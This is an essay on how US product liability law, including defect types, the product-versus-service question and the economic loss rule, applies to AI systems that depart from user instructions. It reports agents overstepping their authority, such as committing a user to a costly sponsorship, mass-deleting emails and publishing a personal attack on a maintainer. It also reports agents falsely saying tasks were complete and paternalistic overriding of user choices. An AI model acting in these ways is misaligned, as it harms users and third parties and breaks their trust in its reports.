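# Product Defect Law and AI Systems That Depart From User Instructions

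## How AI systems depart from instructions, and what product liability law asks

Product liability is the body of law that decides when the maker or seller of a product must pay for harm the product causes. In the United States it is mostly state law, much of it made by judges, and it developed around cars, bottled drinks, medicines and factory machinery. AI systems now send messages, edit files and make bookings for users, and they sometimes depart from their instructions. When harm follows, a court has to decide whether the system was defective and who must pay. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on liability for AI agents, Yao (2026) observes that public and legal debate tends to offer only two answers: the user is responsible, because the system is a tool carrying out the user's will, or the company is responsible, because the system's output is its product. Neither answer fits well when the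 user did not choose the harmful step and the company did not foresee it.

### The Davos sponsorship

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a very small San Francisco startup, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business leaders and policymakers in Davos, Switzerland. (An AI agent is a system that plans a task and carries it out over several steps, using other software.) Overnight, the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them, and negotiated for a speaking slot, or at least for coffee with people Heyneman wanted to meet. It succeeded after a long exchange with a Swiss businessman, but it also agreed, against Heyneman's original instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

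Heyneman could not pay. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from March, the organisers then threatened to bar him from the event, and he paid nearly 4,000 euros just to attend. Yao argues, as a lawyer would, that Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access to Davos but not to commit him to a major payment.

The newspaper account omits the exact wording of the instruction, which could matter a good deal. A user who writes "get me in, whatever it takes" is in a different position from one who writes "ask whether they have a slot". A court would also want to know whether the software gave Heyneman any chance to approve the deal. Andrew Lee, chief executive of Shortwave, which built the agent, told the reporter that one might let a bot draft any number of emails but stop it from sending any without checking first.

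### Four kinds of departure

A departure from instructions is any act or omission by an AI system that differs from what its user told it to do. Such departures have little else in common, so it helps to separate them.

An error is a departure in which the developer meant the system to follow the instruction and the system failed. In a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, Anthropic's work assistant Claude Cowork permanently corrupted a file it had been asked to edit. Some errors are harder to notice. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts, file systems and the power to run commands. In several cases an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the machine contradicted the report. For instance, an agent might say it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.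 A user who believes such a report has no reason to repair the damage.

The Davos sponsorship is an overstep because the system pursued the user's goal by taking a step the user did not authorise. Oversteps can be clumsy as well as expensive. One agent that Shapira and colleagues studied had no tool for deleting emails. When a conflict arose over keeping something confidential, it disabled its email client altogether, without properly verifying that the sensitive information was gone.

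An outside observer cannot always tell an error from an overstep. Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta's AI lab, asked an agent to organise her email, and it began deleting messages by the thousands. This was an error if the agent misread "organise", but an overstep if it treated an emptier inbox as a tidier one and pursued Yue's goal by a step she had not approved. Yao proposes to settle such cases by checking the interaction log for a chain of declared subgoals and actions that connects the user's objective to the harmful step. If no such chain exists, the system has taken up an aim that nobody gave it. Yao's example is a companion chatbot that drifts towards encouraging self-harm over a long relationship with a vulnerable user. No user asked for that and presumably no developer intended it, so such drift is most naturally classed as an error, though it looks very different from an error such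 as a corrupted file.

A rule-based refusal is a departure in which the developer's rules take priority over the user's instruction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb. The model should put the safety boundary ahead of the request, so the product is working as intended when it refuses.

In a protective departure, the system acts against or beyond the instruction to serve what it estimates to be the user's own interest. Suppose a user dictates an angry email to an employer and says "send it", but the system holds it until morning because the user will probably regret it. The system has substituted its estimate of the user's good for the user's decision. It has not malfunctioned, and there is no third party to protect. Asking "are you sure?" before sending the email would be a milder departure, but still a small one if the instruction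 was to send it now.

Refusals and protective departures overlap. When an AI system refuses a user's request for self-harm instructions, it follows the developer's rule, and that rule exists largely to protect the user. In other cases, the two differ in whose interest is at stake. A refusal to explain bomb-making, for example, protects strangers rather than the user.

### Departures that developers design

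Many departures from a user's instructions are not failures, because the model is behaving as its developer intended. The leading developers publish long documents describing how their models should behave. These rank the developer's rules, the deployer's instructions and the user's instructions, and set out when a model should refuse, ask or warn. (The deployer is the firm that puts a model into service, for example an airline with a booking assistant. OpenAI confusingly calls such a firm a "developer".) Lawyers may use these documents as evidence of intended design.

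OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and exercise judgment in situations those instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent. A model designed for this purpose will inevitably depart from some instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, deployers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

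Each policy in the Spec and each instruction carries a level of authority, and where two conflict the model should follow the higher one in letter and spirit. Neither deployers nor users can override the small set of hard rules at the top. Defaults rank lower, and many apply only until a user says otherwise. A user who asks the model to "roast" them will generally get the roast, because the policy against abuse has less authority than the request. Complying with the bomb request would break a hard rule.

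The October text is fairly explicit about protective departures. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that compares the new version with the old, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the person's and risks paternalism. In OpenAI's own example of the angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret sending it and may help the user think again, but it should not override the user by treating its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

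The same revision also affected oversteps. It moved the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the highest level of authority to the user level, where a user can override it with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regretted the move but relayed an assessment that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do. Even so, in a case like Heyneman's, what the user told the agent about side effects now matters more.

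Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Claude should trust Anthropic most, then the deployer (which Anthropic calls the "operator"), then the user, though Anthropic describes this as a rough order and not a strict hierarchy. Deployers can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against them, and Claude should point users to emergency help when life is at risk, whatever the deployer's instructions. The constitution contains a short list of absolute prohibitions and a lot of guidance that requires judgment. Claude should care about users' long-term wellbeing and also respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. When Claude declines a request, it should say so openly and should not do something else instead unless the user asks. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI as relying on rules of action and Anthropic as emphasizing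 character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened this difference.

Microsoft's document is newer and less settled. The company released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. The draft covers Microsoft's in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*), but not every model Microsoft sells access to. The 37-page draft concentrates on keeping people in meaningful control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). That is close to a direct prohibition on oversteps, at least where a rule stands in the way. Microsoft had not yet used the draft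 in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so for now the draft is evidence only of what the company would like to build.

The three companies' policies are more alike than their different terms make them seem. All three intend their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept a model that voices concern, and neither wants one that quietly replaces the user's request with something it considers better for the user. An agent that silently held back the angry email would be departing from its developer's wishes as well as its user's. The companies differ mostly in how much they leave to the model's judgment, and Anthropic leaves the most. This may make it harder for a lawyer to prove what Claude "should" have done in a given conversation than it would be if Claude followed a ranked rule.

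Models may not behave as these documents describe. OpenAI has tested its own models against the Model Spec and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Newer models have since replaced these. The tests also cover personality and tone, so the shortfall from 100% does not measure how often the models disobey instructions. Still, the figures show that when a model departs from an instruction, the developer may have designed it to do so or tried to prevent it, and the user may not be able to tell which.

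OpenAI's October 2025 classification of what can go wrong separated "execution errors" from "misaligned goals". The October 2026 version blurs this distinction by putting both under failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept the distinction, and a court might well agree, since proving that a system bungled a task takes different evidence from proving that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

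### The minimum of product liability law

A person harmed by a product can usually sue in negligence or under strict liability. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping tests that a sensible company would have run. Under strict liability, the claimant must show only that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm, even if the company was careful.

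Strict liability for products is fairly recent. In the nineteenth century, an injured person could generally sue only a seller they had a contract with. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the later changes in the law as responses to new technology, beginning with the car. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, decided in New York in 1916, Judge Benjamin Cardozo allowed a negligence claim against a manufacturer that had no contract with the injured driver. The next development was mass production. Factories had become closed to public view, and a consumer hurt by an exploding bottle had little hope of proving what went wrong on the assembly line. The manufacturer could test its goods and spread the cost of accidents through insurance or prices.

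The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, took up these arguments in 1965. Its Restatements summarise US common law, and courts often follow them but need not. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts made sellers strictly liable for physical harm caused by a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user or consumer. Courts measured the danger largely by what an ordinary consumer would expect. Many states still base their law on section 402A, which is one reason answers may differ between states.

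Most claims in 1965 concerned products that had come off the line wrong. As products grew more complex, more claimants argued that a product was dangerous even when the factory had made it exactly as planned, and a single test of defectiveness came under strain. In 1998 the Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability divided the subject. Its section 2 recognises three types of defect:

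- A manufacturing defect exists when the product departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. Sharkey gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. This is strict liability in its purest form.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The complaint is about the blueprint, so every unit shares the problem.
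- A warning defect, usually pleaded as failure to warn, exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and their absence made the product not reasonably safe.

In the Davos case, a manufacturing defect claim would require comparing what the agent did with what Shortwave meant its software to do. A design defect claim might concern the lack of an approval step before the agent accepted a contract, and a failure-to-warn claim might concern whether Shortwave told users that the agent could commit them to spending money.

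Although product liability is called strict, the tests for design and warning defects look much like negligence. Sharkey reports that the requirement to point to a reasonable alternative design has not been widely adopted, but that most courts now weigh a design's risks against its usefulness in some form and ask whether a warning was reasonable. This matters for AI systems because a claimant who can call a departure from instructions a manufacturing defect does not have to win an argument about reasonableness, while a claimant attacking the design does.

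The buyer and the user of a defective product can clearly sue. Section 402A expressly left open whether strict liability extended to people who were neither users nor consumers, and courts later extended it to them. The 1998 Restatement refers to harm to persons or property, without limiting liability to users or consumers. A pedestrian hit by a car with defective steering can therefore sue the manufacturer, even if they never bought, drove or sat in the car.

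AI agents can also harm people who don't use them. In February 2026 a volunteer who maintains open-source software reported that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack on him after its proposed code was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom to find bugs, respond to activity and blog, and had not read the post before it was published. Yao treats this as a case that changed character, beginning with a lawful assignment and ending with a publication no human had reviewed. It is doubtful whether product law covers injury to reputation. But the maintainer had given the agent no instructions, and his injury would be the same even if the agent had followed its operator's orders perfectly.

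### Safety and wishes

A good deal of Section 2 sounds as if it were about disobedience. It defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the maker's design, and the definition does not mention the user's instructions. In the rule on warnings, "instructions" means guidance that the manufacturer gives the user. Heyneman's instructions went from the user to the product, and the drafters of 1998 had little reason to think about instructions of that kind.

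With older products this seldom mattered, because responding to the controls was a large part of being safe. A car that does not slow down when the driver presses the brake is dangerous for that very reason. Any consumer would expect it to slow down, so nobody needs to ask separately what the driver wanted. Some AI errors are similar. If a user tells a system to stop and it keeps deleting files, any court familiar with faulty brakes would recognise the complaint.

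In other cases, whether a system obeyed does not settle whether it was safe. A model that gives a suicidal user the method they asked for has followed the instruction, but few people would call it safe. The Davos agent endangered no person or property, but it did something its user plainly had not wanted. The held-back email is a harder case. Holding it back might save the user's job or deprive them of the chance to resign on their own terms, and deciding which outcome was better for the user is not obviously a judgment about product safety. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, starts from what the person giving the instruction wanted, while product law starts from the danger the product poses. To hear Heyneman's grievance under product law, a court would have to treat "I never told it to buy a sponsorship" as a claim that the software was not reasonably safe, and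 section 2 contains no rule for doing that.

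## Whether an AI system is a product, and which losses can be claimed

A court applies the defect tests of section 2 only if the thing that caused the harm was a product and tort law compensates that kind of harm. (Tort law covers civil wrongs such as negligence, as distinct from broken agreements.) Many complaints about AI systems fail one of these conditions. Heyneman's complaint probably fails the second, in which case no court would consider whether his agent was defective.

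### Products, services and ideas

Section 402A, the 1965 rule that many states still follow, does not define "product" but gives examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. Section 19 of the 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Services do not count, even when a business sells them.

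Strict liability excludes services because of how the doctrine developed. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay on California law, explains that a service provider usually deals directly with the customer and shapes the work to that customer's needs, so negligence is easier to prove against a service provider than against a distant manufacturer. On this reasoning, an AI model that serves millions of strangers through the same app looks more like the manufacturer. But it also composes a new answer for each user, which favours calling it a service.

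Courts also exclude ideas from the definition of a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the western states accepted that the physical book was a product but held that the information in it was not, partly because liability without fault might discourage authors and publishers from sharing ideas.

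Ten years earlier, in *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen*, the same court had upheld a finding that an aeronautical chart was a defective product. An airliner had crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The figures on the pilots' chart were correct, but its top and side views of the approach appeared to use the same scale when the scales differed by a factor of five. The judges in *Winter* reconciled the two cases by comparing the chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use without reflecting on it, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They also suggested, without deciding, that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

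This distinction helps sort departures from instructions. When a chatbot wrongly tells a user that a mushroom is edible, its answer is much like the encyclopedia. An agent that deletes the wrong folder is closer to the faulty compass, because it causes harm without anyone reading or believing anything. By this logic, the errors and oversteps of agents should pass the product test more easily than the errors of chatbots that only answer, although the court in the leading chatbot case drew the line elsewhere.

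### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, when he was 14, Sewell Setzer III began using Character A.I., an app in which chatbots play characters. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on similar technology.

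The defendants argued that the app was a service and its output was speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. The judge noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms such as stuttering. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

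The judge cited *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial court had treated that app as a product because the claim concerned how it worked rather than any idea it expressed. *Garcia* is harder, since the words themselves were a large part of what allegedly hurt Sewell. The judge answered that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This test is generous to plaintiffs, since almost any harmful output from a chatbot is possible only because of some design choice. A defendant would say that the exception for ideas would then exclude very few claims.

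Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, report that the court agreed Character A.I. was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The wording of the order favours the first reading, but the judge was deciding only whether the case could proceed and had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She also declined to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. She later refused to let the defendants appeal at once, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, before any jury or appeals court had tested her distinction. The court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit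 linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement in principle also covered suits by other families, as Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

In the conversations Garcia quoted, the chatbots mostly played along with her son, and she did not complain that they disobeyed him. But her case offers a way to frame a claim for someone harmed when an AI system departs from instructions. Heyneman, for instance, would do better to complain about the software's lack of an approval step than about the texts it sent to the Swiss businessman.

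### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman, known as K.G.M., who had become addicted to social media as a child. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that the jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation, recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible.

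The jury decided claims of negligence and negligent failure to warn, not product liability, although the evidence was about design features such as autoplay and endless feeds. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed the product liability claims in October 2023, holding that social media platforms are not products. According to SCOCAblog, she reasoned that nobody can touch a platform and that people use it in such different ways that the usual tests of a defective design do not fit. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's summary of the ruling gives another reason, which is that the claimants were mainly attacking what the companies knew and intended, and negligence law naturally covers such claims.

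Other judges in the same state disagree. A federal court in California, handling a parallel group of social media cases, assessed the platforms' functions one at a time instead of deciding whether whole platforms are products, and allowed product claims over some functions. In *Neville v. Snap*, a case about minors who bought fentanyl through Snapchat, a California state judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims continue. Courts have also split over whether the Uber app is a product.

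Lists of states that treat software as a product therefore need some care. O'Neill and Damsky (2025) say in *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* that courts in six states have already deemed software a product. But their Florida example is a magistrate judge's recommendation that the trial judge never adopted, their California example is one side of the split just described, and their Texas example, *Fresh Coat v. K-2*, concerned synthetic stucco rather than software.

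Kuhl applied the distinction between conduct and content to a different question from the one in *Garcia*, which was whether Section 230 protected Meta. That section of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. Meta argued that endless scrolling had only led K.G.M. to content made by others. Kuhl answered in a November 2025 ruling, the Los Angeles Superior Court's *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (2025), that a feature which drives someone to keep viewing harmful content may still be a cause of harm in its own right, and she left the question to the jury. Jurors were told to disregard the content of the posts and videos. When Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June 2026, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform",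 as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Google and Meta each said they would appeal or expected a reversal.

Other users write the posts on Instagram, but a chatbot's words come from the developer's own system. This weakens any defence based on other people's content. It also makes the distinction between design and content harder to apply, because the words are what the design produces. The difficulty mostly disappears when the case concerns an agent's actions. If a system holds back a user's angry email until morning, the complaint is about something the system did, and the case may involve no harmful content.

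K.G.M. won without product status, and other claimants have also sued without relying on it. O'Neill and Damsky describe *Maynard v. Snapchat*, in which people injured in a crash blamed a Snapchat feature that recorded the driver's speed. They sued only in negligence, probably because Georgia's strict liability statute covers only "personal property sold as new", and the state's supreme court let the design claim proceed. So a claimant who fails the product test loses strict liability but can still try to prove negligence. Losing strict liability may matter little for a complaint about design or warnings, since those tests already resemble negligence. It could matter a great deal for a complaint about an error, because the claimant can no longer bring a manufacturing defect claim.

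### Chatbots in the courts in 2026

No American court appears to have decided in 2026 whether a chatbot is a product, although many cases raise the question. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June more than twenty suits were pending against OpenAI, and that Florida had become the first state to sue the company, in a complaint that called ChatGPT a dangerous product. In February a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). McWaters and Stubblefield take the title as a sign that judges are receptive to the product liability theory. It is a weak sign, because a court can title a group of cases without ruling on any legal question.

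The one notable federal ruling was procedural. In April Judge Richard Seeborg allowed a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself to continue alongside the state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). OpenAI has also asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, "much less a defective one" (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Some American bills would settle the question by declaring AI systems to be products.

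A Chinese court clearly reached the opposite conclusion. A user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot still replied that the information was right. Its replies also included a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

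The user lost, and CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an article by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, sets out the court's reasoning. The court classed generative AI as a service because it lacks the standardised, stable and inspectable quality of a product, and because strict liability would burden developers and hold back innovation. The user therefore had to prove fault. The court found no fault, because the developer had displayed warnings that answers might be inaccurate and had used the accuracy measures common in the industry. It also found that the user had suffered no actual harm and that the promise of compensation did not bind the developer.

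The court published only a summary, on 29 December 2025, and the full judgment was not public when the two lawyers wrote. Independent accounts agree on the main points. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, confirms that the court refused to apply strict product liability, and the news site Sixth Tone reports the decision as the first of its kind in China. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026 rather than December. Neither side appealed. The court left room for stricter duties where a system gives medical advice or emotional companionship. The case concerned a chatbot's wrong answer, and the court's argument about inspectable quality might be less persuasive for an agent that moves a file from one folder to another.

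### Which losses count

Even if a court accepts that an AI system is a product, the claimant must have suffered a kind of loss that the law allows them to recover. Under the economic loss rule, a person who has suffered only financial harm usually cannot recover in tort and must rely on contract. O'Neill and Damsky warn lawyers who might bring AI claims to expect this defence, including in states that treat software as a product.

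Under Section 21 of the 1998 Restatement, product liability claimants can recover for injury to themselves, for damage to their property other than the defective product itself, and for the financial losses that follow from either. They can also recover some losses that result from injury to another person, such as a close relative. If a phone battery explodes and burns a surgeon's hand, the surgeon can claim lost earnings as well as medical bills. If the phone merely stops working and a salesperson misses a deal, the salesperson has no product liability claim for the loss.

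The US Supreme Court explained the reasoning in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a shipping case about turbines that had damaged only themselves. A commercial buyer worried about a product's performance can negotiate a warranty or buy insurance. Tort liability for disappointed expectations would have no obvious limit, since one failed machine can cost its owner's customers money, and their customers too. The argument is weaker for individuals who click "accept" on terms they can't negotiate, but courts often apply the rule to consumers as well.

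A wasted payment is the standard example of a loss that falls outside tort. If a user tells an agent to book a refundable ticket and it books a non-refundable one, the user has lost only money. But a financial error can lead to physical harm. O'Neill and Damsky imagine an insurer whose fraud-detection system freezes payments after a hurricane, so that roofs stay unrepaired and mould spreads through the houses. If an agent fails to pay a heating bill as instructed and the pipes freeze and burst, the flooded floor is also property damage. The claimant would still have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the flood, but the economic loss rule would not bar the claim.

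Lost data is disputed. A user's files are plainly not part of the software that deleted them, so they satisfy the requirement of being something other than the product. The doubt is whether they are property of the kind the rule has in mind. American courts have faced a similar question when reading insurance policies and have given different answers. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that a power cut which wiped programming from a company's computers had caused "physical damage", because the company had lost the use of the machines. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting the words of a policy, so neither decision controls a product liability claim. (The European Union's new rules treat software as a product and cover some losses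 of data.)

### What contract and consumer law leave

A user with a purely financial loss can sue for breach of contract if the system did not do what the seller promised. American sales law also implies some promises, including that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Courts have often applied these rules to packaged software, but it is less certain that they cover a subscription to an online agent. The seller's terms are usually a larger obstacle. Sellers can disclaim the implied promises in clear language and exclude liability for knock-on losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable, which may leave the user with only a refund. The law presumes that an exclusion is unconscionable when it covers bodily injury from consumer goods, but not when it covers commercial losses.

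Consumer protection statutes offer a second possibility. Under Florida's, a plaintiff must show a deceptive act or unfair practice, causation and actual damages, but need not show that the defendant sold a product. The judge in *Garcia* let such a claim proceed because, allegedly, many of the app's characters insisted that they were real people and some presented themselves as licensed therapists. A user whose agent overspent would have to find a comparable deception, such as an advertisement promising that the agent always asks before it pays. If the marketing was honest and the agent simply did the wrong thing, the user would have little basis for a deception claim.

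### The Davos sponsorship and a deleted database

Heyneman's claim might well pass the product test, because a company supplied the agent as software and he could frame his complaint around the missing approval step. But the economic loss rule would probably bar a product liability claim against Shortwave, since nobody was hurt and nothing he owned was damaged. Whether he ever owed the organisers the sponsorship money is a question for agency law.

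His remaining claims would rest on his contract with Shortwave and whatever the company had told him about its agent. Consumer law may not help him much. One of California's main consumer statutes protects people who buy for personal, family or household purposes, and Heyneman was promoting his startup. Another generally lets private claimants recover only money that the defendant obtained from them. That might cover his subscription fee, but not what he paid to attend, which went to somebody else.

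The deleted database is a closer case. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to update its website without touching the live customer database, but the agent deletes the database. The servers still work and nobody is injured. The company would argue that the records were its own property and existed before it used the agent. It could cite *Saratoga Fishing v. Martinac* (1997), in which the Supreme Court treated equipment added by a ship's first owner as separate from the defective ship. The developer would reply that records are not tangible, and that lost sales are the kind of risk that businesses allocate by contract.

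If the court treats the deletion as damage to other property, section 21 allows the company to claim the cost of rebuilding the records and the sales it lost as a result of the deletion. If not, the company has to rely on its contract, which may well limit damages to the fees it paid over the past year.

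## Manufacturing defect: measuring a departure against the intended design

For someone harmed by an AI system that departed from user instructions, a manufacturing defect claim is the most attractive of the three kinds of defect claim. Under section 2(a) of the 1998 Restatement, a product is defective if it departs from its intended design "even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it. Evidence of careful testing is therefore no defence, though it might win a design case for the manufacturer.

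Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, an early advocate of strict liability, called manufacturing processes "frequently valuable secrets" in a passage that Lawfare quotes. That description fits the training of a large AI model at least as well as it fits a factory. To benefit from strict liability, though, the claimant has to prove a departure from the developer's plan, and with an AI system that plan is often unclear.

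### Identical copies

A typical manufacturing defect affects one unit among many, such as a bottle with a crack or a car with a loose bolt. Every copy of a released AI model, by contrast, contains the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds), and a technician can confirm that two copies match exactly. Yet a single output can still contradict what the developer wanted, because most systems choose among likely outputs partly at random and users put them in situations that nobody tested.

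Suppose an AI system runs the cutting machine in a small workshop, and the developer's specification requires it to halt whenever the user says "stop". It halts 99,999 times in 100,000, but once it keeps cutting and injures the user's hand. A court that compares copies of the system will find no defect, because the injured user's copy matches everyone else's. A court that compares the machine's behaviour with the specification will find a defect every time the machine fails to halt, which would be ten times a day if users gave a million stop commands a day. It will find a defect even if no engineer knows how to make the failures rarer.

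An exploding bottle was already cracked when it left the factory. The cutting machine that failed to halt had no flaw beforehand that the other machines lacked, because every copy carried the same small risk of failure from the day of sale. Lawyers ordinarily treat a flaw that every unit shares as a matter of design.

A federal judge in Florida took that view in *Benavides v. Tesla*. A Tesla Model S had killed a bystander, Naibel Benavides Leon, while its driver was relying on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The claimants had no evidence that the car's software differed from what Tesla intended. They asked the court to allow their manufacturing claim anyway, because mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects and experts had not yet settled how to classify them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) called the argument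 "specious" and rejected the claim that June. It held that, under Florida law, a manufacturing defect arises when something goes wrong in making the specific product, as opposed to a flaw that occurs "throughout an entire line of products". The claimants went to trial on other theories, chiefly about design, and won $242 million, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

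This was one trial judge applying one state's law, and the claimants did not show her a specification and an output that contradicted it. Her reasoning would still defeat the workshop claim, because every unit in the product line carries the risk of missing a stop command.

A California jury had already considered a manufacturing defect theory. The claimants alleged that Autopilot made a Model 3 veer suddenly off a highway at 65 miles per hour, killing its owner. Few alleged errors could be plainer, but the jury found no manufacturing defect, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

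Some AI systems have manufacturing defects of the familiar kind. A sensor may be faulty, a download may be corrupt, or one server may lack the safety filter that the developer meant to install on all of them. Comparing copies works well in these cases.

### Four candidates for the intended design

Beyond such cases, the result depends on what a court takes the intended design to be. The narrowest definition is the set of trained weights. A working copy always computes what its weights determine, so only corrupt files and broken hardware could produce a departure, and the missed stop command would not be a manufacturing defect. But this definition fits poorly with what anyone intended, since no engineer chose the individual numbers and nobody at the company wanted the machine to keep cutting.

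A published behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, is closer to what people usually mean by a plan. A claimant can read it without a court order and compare it with what the system did. By this measure, departures would be common, given the compliance rates in OpenAI's tests, but most would injure nobody and so give no one a claim. The developer's lawyers would reply that the document states aims, and that a developer who releases a model knowing it complies about nine times in ten intends to sell that model, including its failures.

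The document's wording would matter too, because a judge can easily check an output against "halt when told to stop" but would struggle to check it against "use good judgment". If every departure from the document led to strict liability, developers would have a reason to write vaguer documents.

A third candidate for the intended design is the safety objective, the outcome a safety measure is meant to achieve, such as no crashes or no harmful content. On this view, the harm proves the departure, so the claimant hardly needs the document.

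The last candidate is the user's instruction. Section 2(a) measures a product against the maker's design, so the instruction matters only through that design. If the developer designed the system to follow user instructions within certain limits, an instruction to stop determines what the design requires at that moment. The system departs from its design if it fails to stop, but not if it refuses an instruction because those limits require it to. A court is unlikely to accept the instruction alone as the measure, because every refusal would then be a manufacturing defect, including a refusal to help build a bomb.

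For an AI agent, "intended design" seems most naturally to mean a behaviour document that incorporates the user's instruction in this way. This reading does not remove the difficulty about identical copies, and no court appears to have adopted it.

### Geistfeld's perfection tax

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, makes the most developed argument against using the safety objective as the measure. He is also the Reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so his view may have influence outside academia. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), he argues that the 1998 Restatement already commits courts to that measure, though no one intended it to.

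Geistfeld contrasts AI safety measures with airbags. A manufacturer intends an airbag to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. If the airbag meets those specifications and a passenger is hurt anyway, it has not malfunctioned, because it performed as the manufacturer evidently intended. Geistfeld says developers typically code AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so the developer's evident intention is the safe outcome itself.

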